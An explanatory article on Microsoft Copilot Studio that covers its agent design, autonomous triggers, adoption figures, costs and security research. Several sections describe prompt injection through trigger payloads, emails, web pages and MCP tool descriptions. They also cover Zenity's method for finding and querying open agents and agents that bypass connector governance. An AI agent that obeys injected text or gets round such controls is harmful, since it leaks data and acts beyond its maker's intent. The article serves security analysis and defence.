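# Microsoft Copilot Studio (2023–2025): low-code autonomous agents for enterprises

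## What Copilot Studio is and how its agents work

Microsoft Copilot Studio is a web application for building AI agents, programs in which a language model answers questions or carries out tasks. Organisations use it to build agents that work with their own documents, databases and business software. Microsoft sells it as a "low-code" tool, meaning that the person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, works with menus, diagrams and plain-language instructions and writes little or no code. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview*, a company can build agents without developers or data scientists. A maker can begin by typing a description of the agent, and the software drafts one from it. The maker then chooses what the agent may read, what it may change and, in many cases, whose access rights it uses.

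Copilot Studio began as Power Virtual Agents, a chatbot builder that Microsoft released for general use in December 2019. The Miami Dolphins, an American football team, used it to answer fans' questions about events, and the Japanese city of Kobe built a bot in two weeks to relieve its phone lines during the pandemic. On 15 November 2023, Microsoft retired the name and moved the product's functions into Copilot Studio, where existing bots kept working (Microsoft, 2023). At its Ignite conference that month, Microsoft said customers could use Copilot Studio to customise Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant in Word, Outlook and the other office programs, or to build separate assistants (Microsoft, 2023). It called these assistants "copilots" and switched to "agents" during 2024.

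### The parts of an agent

Every agent has plain-language instructions that set out its purpose, its manner and, for longer jobs, the order of the steps. The maker can also add topics, which are scripted stretches of conversation or logic. The maker draws each topic as a chain of connected boxes that represent steps such as asking a question, branching on the answer or displaying a message. Microsoft's usual example is a topic called Store hours, which works out which shop a customer means and shows its opening times.

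Knowledge sources are the documents, sites and databases that the agent searches so that its answers draw on the company's own material as well as the model's training. A typical source is a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent can read knowledge sources but not change them. To do more than read and reply, it needs tools, which Microsoft's architecture guide describes as the agent's skills, such as looking up an order, sending an email or running a script. Each tool has defined inputs and outputs. Many tools reach other companies' systems through connectors, which are ready-made links to products such as SAP or ServiceNow. Microsoft offers thousands of connectors.

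The maker publishes the finished agent to one or more channels, such as a public website, a mobile app, Facebook, Microsoft 365 Copilot or Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. The agent's users may therefore be a few colleagues or anyone on the internet.

### From trigger phrases to plans

Orchestration is Microsoft's term for how an agent chooses among its parts. In classic orchestration, the older mode, the maker writes sample phrases for each topic, such as "When do you open?", and the software matches the user's message to the nearest topic and runs only that topic's script. If nothing matches, the agent can search its knowledge sources. Before that fallback existed, a bot would ask the user to rephrase and, after two failures, hand the conversation to a person.

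Generative orchestration replaces the matching with a planner. A language model reads the user's message and the names and descriptions of the topics, tools and knowledge sources that the maker has attached. It then writes a plan that lists the steps in order and specifies which outputs feed into later steps, and the platform executes it. *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)*, a 2024 Microsoft page, gives some small examples. In one, a user asks for store hours and the location of her nearest store, and the planner selects a topic for each request and chains them. In another, the user has already established that her nearest store is in Kirkland and asks about the weather "there". The planner picks the weather tool and fills in Kirkland from the earlier conversation.

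The table condenses the comparisons that Microsoft draws in *Enhancing productivity with Generative AI*, a training page, and in a Microsoft release plan.

| | Classic orchestration | Generative orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Match between the user's words and trigger phrases | Model's reading of each topic's description |
| Parts in one reply | A single topic, with knowledge search as a fallback | Any combination of topics, tools and knowledge |
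| Tools | Run only from inside a topic | Model can call them directly |
| Missing details | Maker scripts the question | Model writes the question |
| Final answer | Maker scripts the message | Model writes the message |

This flexibility makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict. Makers can tell what an agent will do by reading the branches of a classic topic, but with a planner, behaviour depends on wording, including the wording of labels that used to serve only to keep things organised. Microsoft tells makers that an agent is more likely to use a tool at the right moment if it is named "TranslateText" rather than "Flow1", and that overlapping descriptions can lead an agent to try several things at once. It recommends that makers ask the agent a hard question, inspect the plan on a diagram called the activity map, change one description and ask again.

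Generative orchestration became generally available (open to all customers for production use) for English-language agents in March 2025, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025), and it is now the default. In May 2026 Microsoft introduced a new version of the planner that, on the company's own usage data, scored about 20% better in evaluations while using half as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process. By September 2026 makers could choose among three "harnesses", the software that runs between the agent and the model. Gomez (2026) warned in *Copilot Studio* that this choice is easy to overlook and can matter later, because automated flows built in Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow product, cannot use the Copilot Studio connector to call agents on one of the three harnesses.

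### Agents that start without a user

All of these features relied on a person typing to the agent. At its Build conference for developers on 21 May 2024, Microsoft announced agents that could start work without a typed message. *Build Copilot in Microsoft 365* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2024) reports the company's example of an agent that handles an order from receipt to fulfilment and suggests substitutes for out-of-stock items. Microsoft (2024) describes another agent that responds to an incoming email by looking up the sender, reading the earlier correspondence, checking inventory and replying, and that eventually closes the ticket, perhaps days later. At that stage, only customers in a private preview, an early-access programme, could try these agents.

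On 21 October 2024, at an event in London, Microsoft (2024) announced that "autonomous agents" would enter public preview at Ignite, which they did in November. They became generally available on 24 March 2025, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, which Ferreira reposted in *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. The company's monthly round-up confirmed the March release.

An event trigger is a rule that starts the agent when something happens, such as a file appearing in a folder, a colleague completing a task, or a set amount of time passing. Event triggers work only with generative orchestration, so a model always does the planning for an agent that starts this way. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* gives the example of an agent that checks for duplicate customer accounts in Dataverse, Microsoft's database service for business applications. A run goes as follows, with the set-up details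 taken from the same guide.

1. The maker chooses the trigger "When a row is added, modified or deleted", selects the table to watch, and authorises the connection by signing in. The maker also attaches the tools the job needs, among them one that creates tasks in To Do, Microsoft's task-list program.
2. The maker writes instructions in two places. The trigger gets the one that belongs to this event: look for duplicate account names in the same table. The agent's general instructions cover what comes next: if there is a duplicate, create a task to investigate, and include the details.
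3. The maker tests the agent and publishes it. Until then it does not react to the trigger automatically.
4. Someone adds a row. The trigger registers the event and produces a trigger payload, a message in plain text or in JSON (a standard format for structured data). The payload holds the contents of the row and the maker's instruction for this event, and a connector delivers it to the agent as a message.
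5. The model reads the payload alongside the general instructions and makes its plan. It can call only the tools and topics that the maker attached. If it finds the same account name elsewhere in the table, it calls the To Do tool and fills in the task's details.
6. The Activity page keeps a record of each step. If a tool fails or lacks permission, the run ends there.

Microsoft advises makers to have an agent call fewer than 15 tools or topics in a row, because longer sequences can become unreliable. Each payload counts as a billable message, so a timer that runs every ten minutes generates 144 billable messages a day.

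### Instructions and outside text in one message

The payload is convenient for makers, but it is also the most vulnerable part of the design because it combines, in one message, the maker's instruction and text that may have come from a stranger. Unlike a conventional program, which keeps commands and data apart, a language model receives both as text and has to infer which is which.

If customers fill in the account table through a form on the company's website, one of them could use the company-name field to tell the agent to do something else. If the model obeys that text as if it were an instruction from the agent's maker, the customer has carried out a prompt injection. The attacker only needs a way to put text where a trigger will pick it up, not a password or an account inside the company. For an agent triggered by incoming email, knowing the address may be enough.

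When Microsoft announced autonomous agents in October 2024, it listed prompt injection among the risks its safeguards were meant to mitigate. Yet in its guide to event triggers, it assures makers that agents act only on their author's design and instructions. The maker does fix the choice of tools in advance, but the assurance is too strong because the payload's format doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the contents of a row purely as data.

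The fixed choice of tools does limit the harm. A duplicate checker that can act only on a To Do list can do little more than clutter that list. An agent that can send email can do more harm, particularly if the model fills in the recipient as well as the message. Makers can set an input themselves when it never varies, and fixing the recipient gives an attacker far less to work with. Microsoft also recommends narrowing the conditions that fire a trigger, which reduces the amount of outside text that reaches the agent, and telling the agent in its instructions how to handle payload data. The instructions are a weaker defense because they only add more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's.

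### Whose access the agent uses

An agent can access whatever its credentials allow. For autonomous agents, the documented rule through 2025 was that an event trigger could sign in only with the maker's credentials, and that an agent meant to run unattended had to use those credentials for every tool that required a sign-in. The reason was that a tool that asks for the user's own sign-in stops an unattended run, because nobody is there to answer the prompt.

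As a side effect, people who can talk to a published agent may be able to retrieve data or perform actions under the maker's authority. Microsoft describes the same risk for ordinary chat agents whose tools use the maker's credentials. For example, a payroll manager who builds an agent for holiday requests on her own login could let colleagues look up data that only she has permission to see, within the limits of the tools she attached. Copilot Studio shows makers a reminder of this risk before they publish an agent with an authenticated trigger, but still lets them publish it.

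Administrators can block event triggers altogether through a data policy, a rule on which connectors and features agents may use. From September 2025 they could also try a preview of a setting that forbids maker credentials in an agent's tools, so each user has to sign in. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio, that setting became generally available on 25 August 2026, switched off by default. It is poorly suited to unattended agents under the older rule, because those agents worked only with the maker's sign-in.

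Microsoft began to loosen the rule in 2026. Another notice reposted by itelio gave 30 July as the start of a public preview in which triggers can run on the end user's credentials. Triggers already built on Power Automate continue to work as before. In October, Moore (2026) announced in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* that some newer agents can have their own accounts.

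### How much to leave to the model

In its architecture guide, Microsoft divides an agent's work into three layers according to how much damage a mistake would do. It does not advise makers to leave every decision to the planner.

Payments, deletions and other irreversible operations belong in fixed logic, where a topic or flow carries out the steps in the order the maker wrote, without interpretation by the model. The maker can prevent the planner from calling such an operation directly, or put it in a topic that requires confirmation first. For medium-risk work, Microsoft suggests human checkpoints, such as having a manager review the agent's drafts or having the agent escalate cases above a certain value. Free planning is for low-risk work, such as answering routine questions and looking things up.

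This is sound advice, but makers don't have to follow it. Microsoft describes the planner as seeking approval for sensitive actions, but the same guide also tells makers to set explicit boundaries and enforce them with confirmation steps, approval flows or conditions on the triggers. A maker who skips that work relies on the model's judgement and whatever policies the administrators have set.

Autonomous agents also can't use the simplest checkpoint, a confirmation question in the chat such as "Are you sure you want to delete all records?", because no one is there to answer it. They need to get approval from someone outside the chat. In November 2025, Microsoft previewed an action that pauses a flow, sends questions to designated reviewers through Outlook and resumes with their answers, according to its *What's new in Copilot Studio* page.

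### Additions from March 2025 onwards

On March 25, 2025, Microsoft released a preview of deep reasoning, which lets an agent use slower models such as OpenAI's o1 for complicated problems. Agent flows became generally available on March 31. These are rule-based sequences that run the same way each time, hundreds or thousands of times a day if necessary, and they suit work that Microsoft doesn't want makers to leave to the planner.

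The same month, Microsoft previewed support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for an agent to get tools and data from an outside server. The connection imports each tool's name, inputs and description and keeps them up to date, so the maker no longer has to copy them out. Because the planner chooses tools largely by name and description, whoever runs the server can change what the agent does by editing a description.

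At its Build conference in May 2025, Microsoft announced agents that delegate tasks to one another, a feature then in private preview (MSDynamicsWorld, *Microsoft enhances Copilot Studio for broader automation, development scenarios*, 2025). By November, the feature was on Microsoft's list of releases. Support for the agent-to-agent protocol, a common format for such exchanges, became generally available in April 2026.

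Computer use extends an agent's reach the furthest because it lets the agent operate software through the screen. Ordinary tools need an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and many older business systems have none. Microsoft opened a research preview of computer use in April 2025. The maker describes the task in plain language, and a model then looks at the display and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard to click buttons and type into fields. Companies had long used scripts for this kind of automation, but the scripts tended to break when a button moved. Microsoft says the model adapts to such changes.

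This helps companies such as Graebel, which manages employee relocations. Graebel receives most requests as free-form emails, and its in-house system, Global Connect, had no API. Earlier automation was too rigid, so staff did much of the data entry by hand. Graebel built an agent that reads each email, checks the request against business rules, enters the order in Global Connect through its on-screen interface and passes exceptions to a workflow.

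Microsoft has given both May and September 2025 as the start of the public preview of computer-using agents. *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026) announced their general availability on 13 May 2026. With the public preview, Microsoft added secure storage for the logins an agent needs and an allow-list of the websites and applications it may operate. A run stops if the agent tries to leave the list. The list doesn't control what the agent reads on permitted sites, where pages can contain text from strangers, as emails can.

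## What usage figures and customer reports show about adoption

The main public figures on how many companies use Copilot Studio come from Microsoft, which has changed what it counts. Chief executive Satya Nadella gives them in his opening remarks on quarterly earnings calls. In 2024 he counted organisations that had used Copilot Studio. In 2025 he added the agents they had created, and in 2026 he switched to counting large companies with "active" agents. Through July 2026, he gave no number in those remarks for autonomous agents, which start work without a user.

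### Organisations that have used it

Microsoft (2024) told investors on 30 July 2024 that 50,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio, up more than 70% in a quarter. It reported more than 100,000 on 30 October (Microsoft, 2024), more than 160,000 on 29 January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and more than 230,000 three months later (Microsoft, 2025). The last total included 90% of the Fortune 500. Quarterly growth slowed from about 100% in autumn 2024 to about 44% in early 2025, but the number of organisations added rose each quarter.

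Microsoft also said on the two 2024 calls that 480,000 and then nearly 600,000 organisations had used AI features across Power Platform, its wider set of low-code tools. These much larger totals are not counts of Copilot Studio customers.

All of the Copilot Studio totals count organisations that have ever used the product, so they can only go up. A bank that built one test bot in early 2024 and forgot about it counts as much as a bank with hundreds of agents at work. Advania's *analysing microsoft results q3 fy25*, a post on the IT company's community forum, guessed that the April figure included lots of agents called "MyFirstAgent1", but still took it as a solid sign that people were building. That guess was one person's hunch, but nothing in Nadella's remarks rules it out, and he gave no new total on any of the next five calls.

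### Agents created

In January 2025, Microsoft also said that organisations using Copilot Studio had created more than 400,000 custom agents in three months, more than double the previous quarter's total. In April the quarterly figure was over 1 million, up 130%, but it explicitly included agents made in SharePoint. SharePoint agents take far less effort to make. Nadella told investors that a customer could turn any SharePoint site into an agent with a single click.

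But the wider definition doesn't seem to explain the jump. Growth of 130% implies a starting point of about 435,000, which is close to the January figure. Either SharePoint agents were rare before 2025, or the January count already included them, in which case Microsoft has never told investors how many agents customers built in Copilot Studio alone.

On 30 July 2025, Microsoft (2025) said customers had created 3 million agents with the two tools in the fiscal year that ended in June. Subtracting the earlier quarters leaves roughly 1.4 million for April to June, if the company counted the same way all year. By that estimate, growth in the number of agents created per quarter slowed from 130% to about 40%.

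Counts of agents created don't show how many are used. Nadella said in January that building an agent was becoming as simple as making an Excel spreadsheet, so many agents may be made and then abandoned, as spreadsheets often are. The counts also don't separate published agents from drafts, or agents that answer questions about the holiday policy from those that process orders.

### From "created" to "active"

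On its earnings call of 29 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that the total number of agent users had doubled in a quarter. Nadella gave no starting figure, nor did the company say how many organisations were using agents or how many agents existed. The figure may include users of other companies' agents, since he had just discussed those from Adobe, SAP and other software companies as well as the ones customers build themselves.

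Microsoft changed the measure again on 28 January 2026, when it said that over 80% of the Fortune 500 had active agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, another of its low-code tools (Microsoft, 2026). By 29 April the share was nearly 90% (Microsoft, 2026). This is better evidence of use than a count of everyone who had tried the product. But Nadella didn't define "active", which could mean anything from one conversation a month to thousands of runs a day, or say how many agents a company needed to qualify. The figure covers only Fortune 500 companies, nearly all of which had already tried Copilot Studio by April 2025, and excludes the other 230,000 or so organisations in the earlier total.

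The 90% of companies that had used Copilot Studio in April 2025 can't be compared directly with the 80% that had active agents nine months later, because a company could count toward the second figure with Agent Builder alone. The difference therefore doesn't show that about one in nine companies had given up on Copilot Studio.

On 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 40 million agents registered in Agent 365, its system for managing agents, across tens of thousands of companies, an average of at least 400 per company. However, Agent 365 can also register agents that run on other companies' clouds, and registration does not show that anyone relies on an agent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave no figure for Copilot Studio that day.

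Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent firm that follows the company, wrote on 1 August that Copilot sales and adoption were difficult to quantify from Microsoft's numbers. It couldn't tell, for example, whether the 100 million monthly users of the Copilot family included people on a free chat version. Microsoft has since partly addressed this by reporting paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which rose from 15 million in January 2026 to over 30 million in July. On those calls, Nadella gave neither the number of paying customers nor a revenue figure for Copilot Studio.

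### What customers reported in October 2024

These counts don't measure whether the agents were worth building. For that, Microsoft relied on customer stories. It published the best-known set in October 2024, when it announced that autonomous agents would enter public preview. The stories cover the consulting firm McKinsey, the British pet care chain Pets at Home, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information. Microsoft chose all three customers and published their stories before the public preview began.

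McKinsey, working with Microsoft, was building an agent to speed up taking on new clients. The agent identifies the expertise a project needs, helps staff the team and gives colleagues one place to ask questions. According to Microsoft, a pilot showed that lead time could fall by 90% and administrative work by 30%. Lead time includes waiting, which an agent can reduce by passing on requests immediately, so the 30% figure is the better guide to staff time saved. Microsoft didn't say how many clients the pilot covered, how long it ran or what McKinsey compared it with.

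At Pets at Home, the agent gathers material for the profit protection team, which looks into possible losses. People still review each case and make the decision. William Hewish, the company's chief information officer, said the agent had left his colleagues more time for skilled analysis. Microsoft wrote that the agent "could have the potential" to save a seven-figure sum each year, but gave no calculation to support this projection.

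The Thomson Reuters agent works on legal due diligence, the checks that lawyers carry out before a deal. Initial tests indicated that it could cut the time for several tasks by at least half. Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before*, published for the same announcement, said that "some tasks" could take half the time. Neither version identifies the tasks or gives their share of the whole job. If they took a fifth of the lawyers' time, halving that would save a tenth. The agent also draws on CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' own AI product for lawyers, so the savings can't be attributed to Copilot Studio alone.

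McKinsey and Thomson Reuters had run some kind of test, and Pets at Home gave an estimate. None of the three reported a saving measured over months of ordinary use. McKinsey and Thomson Reuters also had a commercial interest in agents. A senior partner at McKinsey spoke in the announcement of their "tremendous potential" for the firm's clients, and Microsoft expected the due diligence agent to bring Thomson Reuters new business. The list also included a fourth customer, the law firm Clifford Chance, but gave no result for it.

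Microsoft was more forthcoming about its own staff. Footnotes to the same Microsoft post give the basis for several internal results:

- A customer support team resolved cases nearly 12% faster in an experiment with 600 participants. The result was statistically significant, but it concerned a question-and-answer function in Copilot, not an agent that anyone had built for the purpose.
- A self-service agent for human resources answered questions with 42% greater accuracy. This was also statistically significant, in an experiment with 33 participants.
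- A custom agent for people shopping on a Microsoft website came with a 21.5% rise in the conversion rate, meaning the share of visitors who began to sign up for a free account. The footnote describes no comparison group.
- One sales team's regular Copilot users brought in 9.4% more revenue per seller than colleagues who seldom used it. Keen sellers may simply be quicker to pick up new tools.

The support experiment is the strongest evidence of these, and the human resources experiment is the most relevant, although Microsoft doesn't say whether it built that agent in Copilot Studio. McKinsey's 90% figure and Thomson Reuters's 50% figure have no similar footnotes, so readers can't judge how far to trust them.

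Two larger trials tested a different product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vodafone staff saved an average of three hours a week in a trial that Microsoft cited in October 2024, and Microsoft said in July 2026 that a trial at NHS England, the English health service, had saved employees 43 minutes a day. These results are weak evidence about agents that a company's employees build for themselves, and weaker evidence about agents that run unsupervised.

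### What it costs to run an agent

An agent also has to save more than it costs. At launch in November 2023, Microsoft charged $200 a month for 25,000 messages, which an organisation's agents could share. That was 0.8 cents per message if the customer used them all. Each maker also needed a licence, which was free.

Suppose a company has an agent that checks for overdue invoices, with a trigger that fires every 10 minutes. At one billable message per payload, the agent uses 4,320 messages in 30 days, about 17% of the allowance, worth roughly $35. The company can run five such agents on one allowance, but a sixth takes it over the limit. If the invoice checker is its only agent, the company still pays the full $200, or about 4.6 cents each time the trigger fires. How often the trigger fires makes a large difference:

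| Trigger fires every | Payloads in 30 days | Share of 25,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 720 | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 4,320 | 17% |
| 5 minutes | 8,640 | 35% |
| Minute | 43,200 | 173% |

These totals count only the payloads, so actual usage would be higher if the agent's replies and tool calls also count. They also assume a fixed schedule. If incoming email triggers the agent, the bill depends on how many emails arrive. An address that receives 500 emails a day would use 15,000 messages a month, and spam counts unless the maker narrows the trigger's conditions.

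By 2026, Microsoft was charging for usage in Copilot Credits. A credit may not buy the same amount of work as a message did in 2023, so the percentages in the table apply only to the launch terms.

Credit consumption is a better measure of adoption than the number of agents, because an abandoned agent that never runs consumes no credits. In April 2026, Microsoft said that its Copilot Credit business had nearly doubled in a quarter as customers built more custom agents. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported from the October call that the number of Copilot customers actively consuming credits had grown by more than 75% in the quarter to September. Demand was clearly rising, but without a starting figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether 75% means hundreds of new customers or tens of thousands. The October figure also covers Copilot as a whole, not just Copilot Studio.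 Later figures may be even harder to interpret, because Microsoft's resellers were preparing for usage-based billing to be switched on by default for eligible services under some Copilot licences.

This kind of spending depends on how much the agents run, although Nadella told investors in October that it is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". On the launch terms, the invoice checker would use its 4,320 messages even in a month with no overdue invoices.

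## What scans of agents in use show about misconfiguration

Much of the public evidence on whether companies set up their agents safely comes from Zenity, a security company whose software finds agents built by a customer's employees and flags those that don't require users to sign in or could leak data. Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, presented its research on 7 August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas, in a talk called "15 Ways to Break Your Copilot". Bargury used to be a senior security architect at Microsoft, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024). He knew the platform well, but his company could also gain customers by publicizing these risks.

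### How Zenity looked for agents

Copilot Studio creates a demonstration website for each agent. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* explains that the addresses of these sites follow patterns, partly because makers keep default settings and choose obvious names. Zenity's researchers wrote a program that guesses addresses in bulk and uses the responses to determine whether each address has no agent, an agent that requires a sign-in, or an agent that will chat with anyone. The program can then question the open agents about their data and tools. Bargury released it at the talk as CopilotHunter so that companies could check their own agents, which also made it available to attackers.

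Bargury told Dark Reading that Zenity had found "tens of thousands" of open agents. Zenity Labs, however, uses "tens of thousands" for all the agents its method showed to exist, before checking whether they were open, and "thousands" for the public ones it could explore. The abstract of the 2024 Black Hat talk *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* also refers to thousands of accessible bots. Most likely, Zenity located tens of thousands of agents and could talk to thousands of them.

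Neither number gives a rate, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how many agents existed. The method also works best on agents with predictable names in a company's default environment, the workspace that every tenant has and that many employees use for experiments. Some of the agents it found may therefore have been tests that weren't connected to anything.

### The fifteen issues

In *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, Bargury (2024) follows two invented employees. Jill, who works in finance, builds an agent to answer her colleagues' recurring questions. Each setting she chooses creates more trouble for Jack, the new head of security, on his first day. The issues fall into four groups.

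| Group | Issues on Bargury's list |
|---|---|
| Access | Chat without a sign-in; publication to outside channels; co-ownership for colleagues; co-ownership for guests |
| Identity | Tools that run on the maker's credentials; passwords or keys written into a connection or flow |
| Data | Unreliable websites as knowledge sources; leaks from uploaded files; oversharing of internal sites and databases; data that leaves the company's region or compliance rules |
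| Unpredictable behaviour | The wrong topic or tool; unplanned operations; destructive actions without confirmation; accidental access to the wrong data; deliberate access by a hostile user |

Access depends first on the sign-in setting. By the time of the talk, a new agent worked only in Teams, where users have already signed in. Its maker had to change that setting to publish it anywhere else, and Bargury complained that the screen practically encouraged the change. With sign-in off, anyone on the internet could use the agent.

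The main identity problem, as in the payroll manager's holiday agent, is that Jill can let a connector run on her own login. This may do little harm when only a few trusted colleagues use the agent, but if it requires no sign-in, anonymous strangers can use her access too. The two settings together are more dangerous than either alone.

When someone adds a SharePoint link as a knowledge source, the agent can search every page beneath it, including pages that people add later. An agent that was safe when it was published can therefore start giving out salary plans six months later if someone adds them under that link, even though nobody has changed the agent.

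Copilot Studio had an option that made an agent ask the user before it did something destructive, such as deleting a record. Microsoft left this option off by default, so an agent that misread a request could take a destructive action without asking.

Fifteen is only a rough count, because some items on the list overlap. Accidental and deliberate access to the wrong data both come from one setting, which lets the model choose a database table based on what the user types. The list also counts co-ownership twice. It doesn't weight its items, so a badly worded tool description counts as much as anonymous access to a company database.

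### Where the 63% figure comes from

Press coverage of the talk popularized two other figures. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy but making it safe*, which drew on Bargury's interview with the technology site The Register, reported that the average large US enterprise already had 3,000 such bots and that 63% of them were discoverable online. The text of Bargury's slides contains neither figure.

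A Zenity report on low-code tools gave a very similar pair of figures a month later. The press release, which ran as CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security* (2024), said that the average large organisation had more than 2,600 active copilots and that 63% of them "were overshared to members of both the enterprise and the public". This is probably the same 63%, but it has a different meaning. Here, an agent that every employee can open counts as overshared even if no outsider can find it, and the release doesn't separate such agents from those that outsiders can find.

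The figure also covers more than Copilot Studio. According to Zenity's *The State of Enterprise Copilots and Low-Code Development*, the company gathered a year of data from many of the world's largest organisations, which used an average of seven copilot and low-code platforms. The press release lists products from Salesforce, ServiceNow, Zapier and OpenAI as well as Microsoft, but it doesn't give the number of organisations or define "overshared". The data most likely came from inside the companies, through the sort of inventory Zenity sells, rather than from the internet scan.

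Microsoft's own counts support this. If each of the Fortune 500 had 2,600 Copilot Studio agents, those companies alone would have had 1.3 million. But Microsoft said all its customers together created just over 400,000 custom agents in the last quarter of 2024, and fewer than half as many in the quarter before. Either the average of 2,600 includes many bots from other platforms, or Zenity's organisations were far from typical.

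The numbers changed further as other writers repeated them. *Copilot Poses Intrinsic Security Risks, Cautions Zenity* (Saha, 2024) reported that Zenity had found 3,000 bots online, when the original figure was 3,000 per enterprise. PC Gamer took 63% of 3,000 and concluded that, if the figures were right, the average Fortune 500 company had about 2,000 bots that would leak confidential information. That would mean nearly a million such bots across 500 companies, but Zenity's scan of the whole internet had found only tens of thousands of agents of any kind. The scan relied on guesswork and would have missed many agents, but it is unlikely to have missed that many.

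### Why a discoverable agent may not leak

An outsider who finds an agent can get confidential material from it only under certain conditions. The agent must accept chats without a sign-in, and its knowledge sources or tools must give it access to confidential material without the user's own login. It must then reveal that material. The Miami Dolphins' bot for fans was meant to be easy to find, and its answers were for the public.

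Zenity's *BlackHat 2024 in review* (2024) calls it "totally fine" for a bot that helps people navigate a public website to be open, so long as it has no link to sensitive internal data. Zenity Labs likewise says that a publicly accessible agent is not necessarily evidence of a vulnerability.

But some agents did leak data. Zenity's researchers retrieved a confidential document belonging to a Fortune 500 company from one of them, and the abstract of the talk mentions sensitive data and corporate credentials. These findings show that the mistake happened at large companies with security departments, but not how often, since Zenity didn't report how many of the thousands of agents it could talk to leaked data.

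### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had begun to tighten the defaults before Bargury spoke. Early agents were public unless the maker changed the setting, and for many months tools ran on the maker's credentials by default. Microsoft followed the Teams-only default with one that requires users to sign in through Entra ID, its identity service. Bargury told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the issues and given administrators new controls, such as a way to stop employees from building public agents. However, PC Gamer noted that the fix did not change existing bots.

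In a statement to The Register, Microsoft thanked Bargury and said that his methods "require prior compromise of a system or social engineering". A stranger can talk to an open agent without either, so the statement better fits the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant, that Bargury presented the next day.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators could now block a custom agent immediately and that sharing an agent with another maker would require consent. It also previewed two settings that address the talk's main concern. One requires an Entra sign-in for every interaction with an agent, and the other requires users to authenticate before an agent calls connectors or flows for them. In April 2026, Microsoft added a status display that shows problems such as missing authentication while someone is working on the agent, according to Help Net Security's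 *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026).

### Are data policies a security barrier?

Many of these controls work through data policies. In Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), Bargury described these policies as a governance tool for turning off features, not a security mechanism, and called them "very easy to bypass". He still advised administrators to use them to turn off Facebook, some other outside channels, and chat without an Entra sign-in.

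A policy that forbids agents without a sign-in prevents makers from accidentally leaving an agent open to the internet, so it is a security barrier in the ordinary sense. Administrators can apply the policy to one environment or to the whole tenant.

A data policy can allow or forbid an email connector, and administrators can disable particular actions within it, but the policy doesn't check whether a permitted email contains a price list or the payroll. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers also warned about agents that avoid a connector's controls by sending web requests directly to the service, which they called "governance bypass". An administrator who blocks the connector therefore has to restrict direct requests as well, which Microsoft suggests doing with another data policy.

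Until the changes of May 2025, administrators had to opt in through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, to have data policies enforced on Copilot Studio agents. Those who wrote a policy but missed this step had less protection than they thought. The changes removed the step for new and existing tenants.

### Microsoft's list of ten misconfigurations

The warning about direct requests came from a list of ten common mistakes that Microsoft's researchers had seen in real organisations. The list appeared eighteen months after Bargury's talk, and four of its items closely resemble items on his list. Several others concern upkeep, such as agents that nobody uses any more or whose owner has left the company.

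Microsoft illustrates the list of ten risks with a help-desk agent. Someone on a support team gives the agent simple instructions and connects it to a company database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) so that it can look up customer information. They then turn off authentication because they see the agent as "only" for internal use. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten risks, but doesn't name them.

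| Microsoft's misconfiguration | On Bargury's 2024 list? | In the help-desk agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation or broad groups | Yes, as co-ownership | Probably |
| No authentication | Yes | Yes |
| Risky direct web requests | No | Not mentioned |
| Email that could carry data out | No | Not mentioned |
| Dormant agents, tools or connections | No | Not mentioned |
| Maker credentials | Yes | Probably |
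| Passwords or keys written into the agent | Yes | Not mentioned |
| MCP tools | No | Yes |
| Generative orchestration without instructions | No | Arguably, if "simple" means incomplete |
| No active owner | No | Not mentioned |

Two risks are certain from the description. Broad sharing is also likely, since the maker sees the agent as being for employees in general. The agent probably uses the maker's credentials too, because the database presumably requires a login and no user provides one. Counting thin instructions as well gives at most five risks, one fewer than "more than half" would require.

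How an agent's risks combine matters more than its exact score. The maker relied on internal sharing for protection, but without authentication anyone with the link can use the agent. If the database tool runs on the maker's login, that person can look up customer records with an employee's permissions. An MCP tool alone is a much weaker warning sign, because Microsoft counts it as a risk even if the maker has set it up carefully. An agent with four flagged risks therefore isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with two.

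Microsoft says readers might be surprised how often agents like this exist, but it doesn't state how many tenants its researchers looked at or what share of agents had any of the ten problems. It does supply ready-made searches for Microsoft Defender, its security product, so a company can count its own misconfigured agents. The list also leaves some doubt about how far the new defaults have reached. Microsoft says that makers sometimes leave authentication off because that was the default, and a few lines later that the recommended default is an Entra sign-in. The first remark may refer to old agents.

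Security teams also could not rely on audit logs to show when a maker removed an agent's sign-in requirement. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that some administrative changes to agents left no audit record, a gap that Microsoft had only partly closed.

### Credentials for agents that work alone

Microsoft's advice on maker credentials is hard to follow for autonomous agents. In its February list, Microsoft advises companies to replace them with the user's or a system's credentials wherever possible. But its guide to event triggers required an agent that ran unattended to use the maker's login throughout. According to the February list, tools use the end user's credentials by default, except for "certain tools", which it doesn't name, that default to the maker's.

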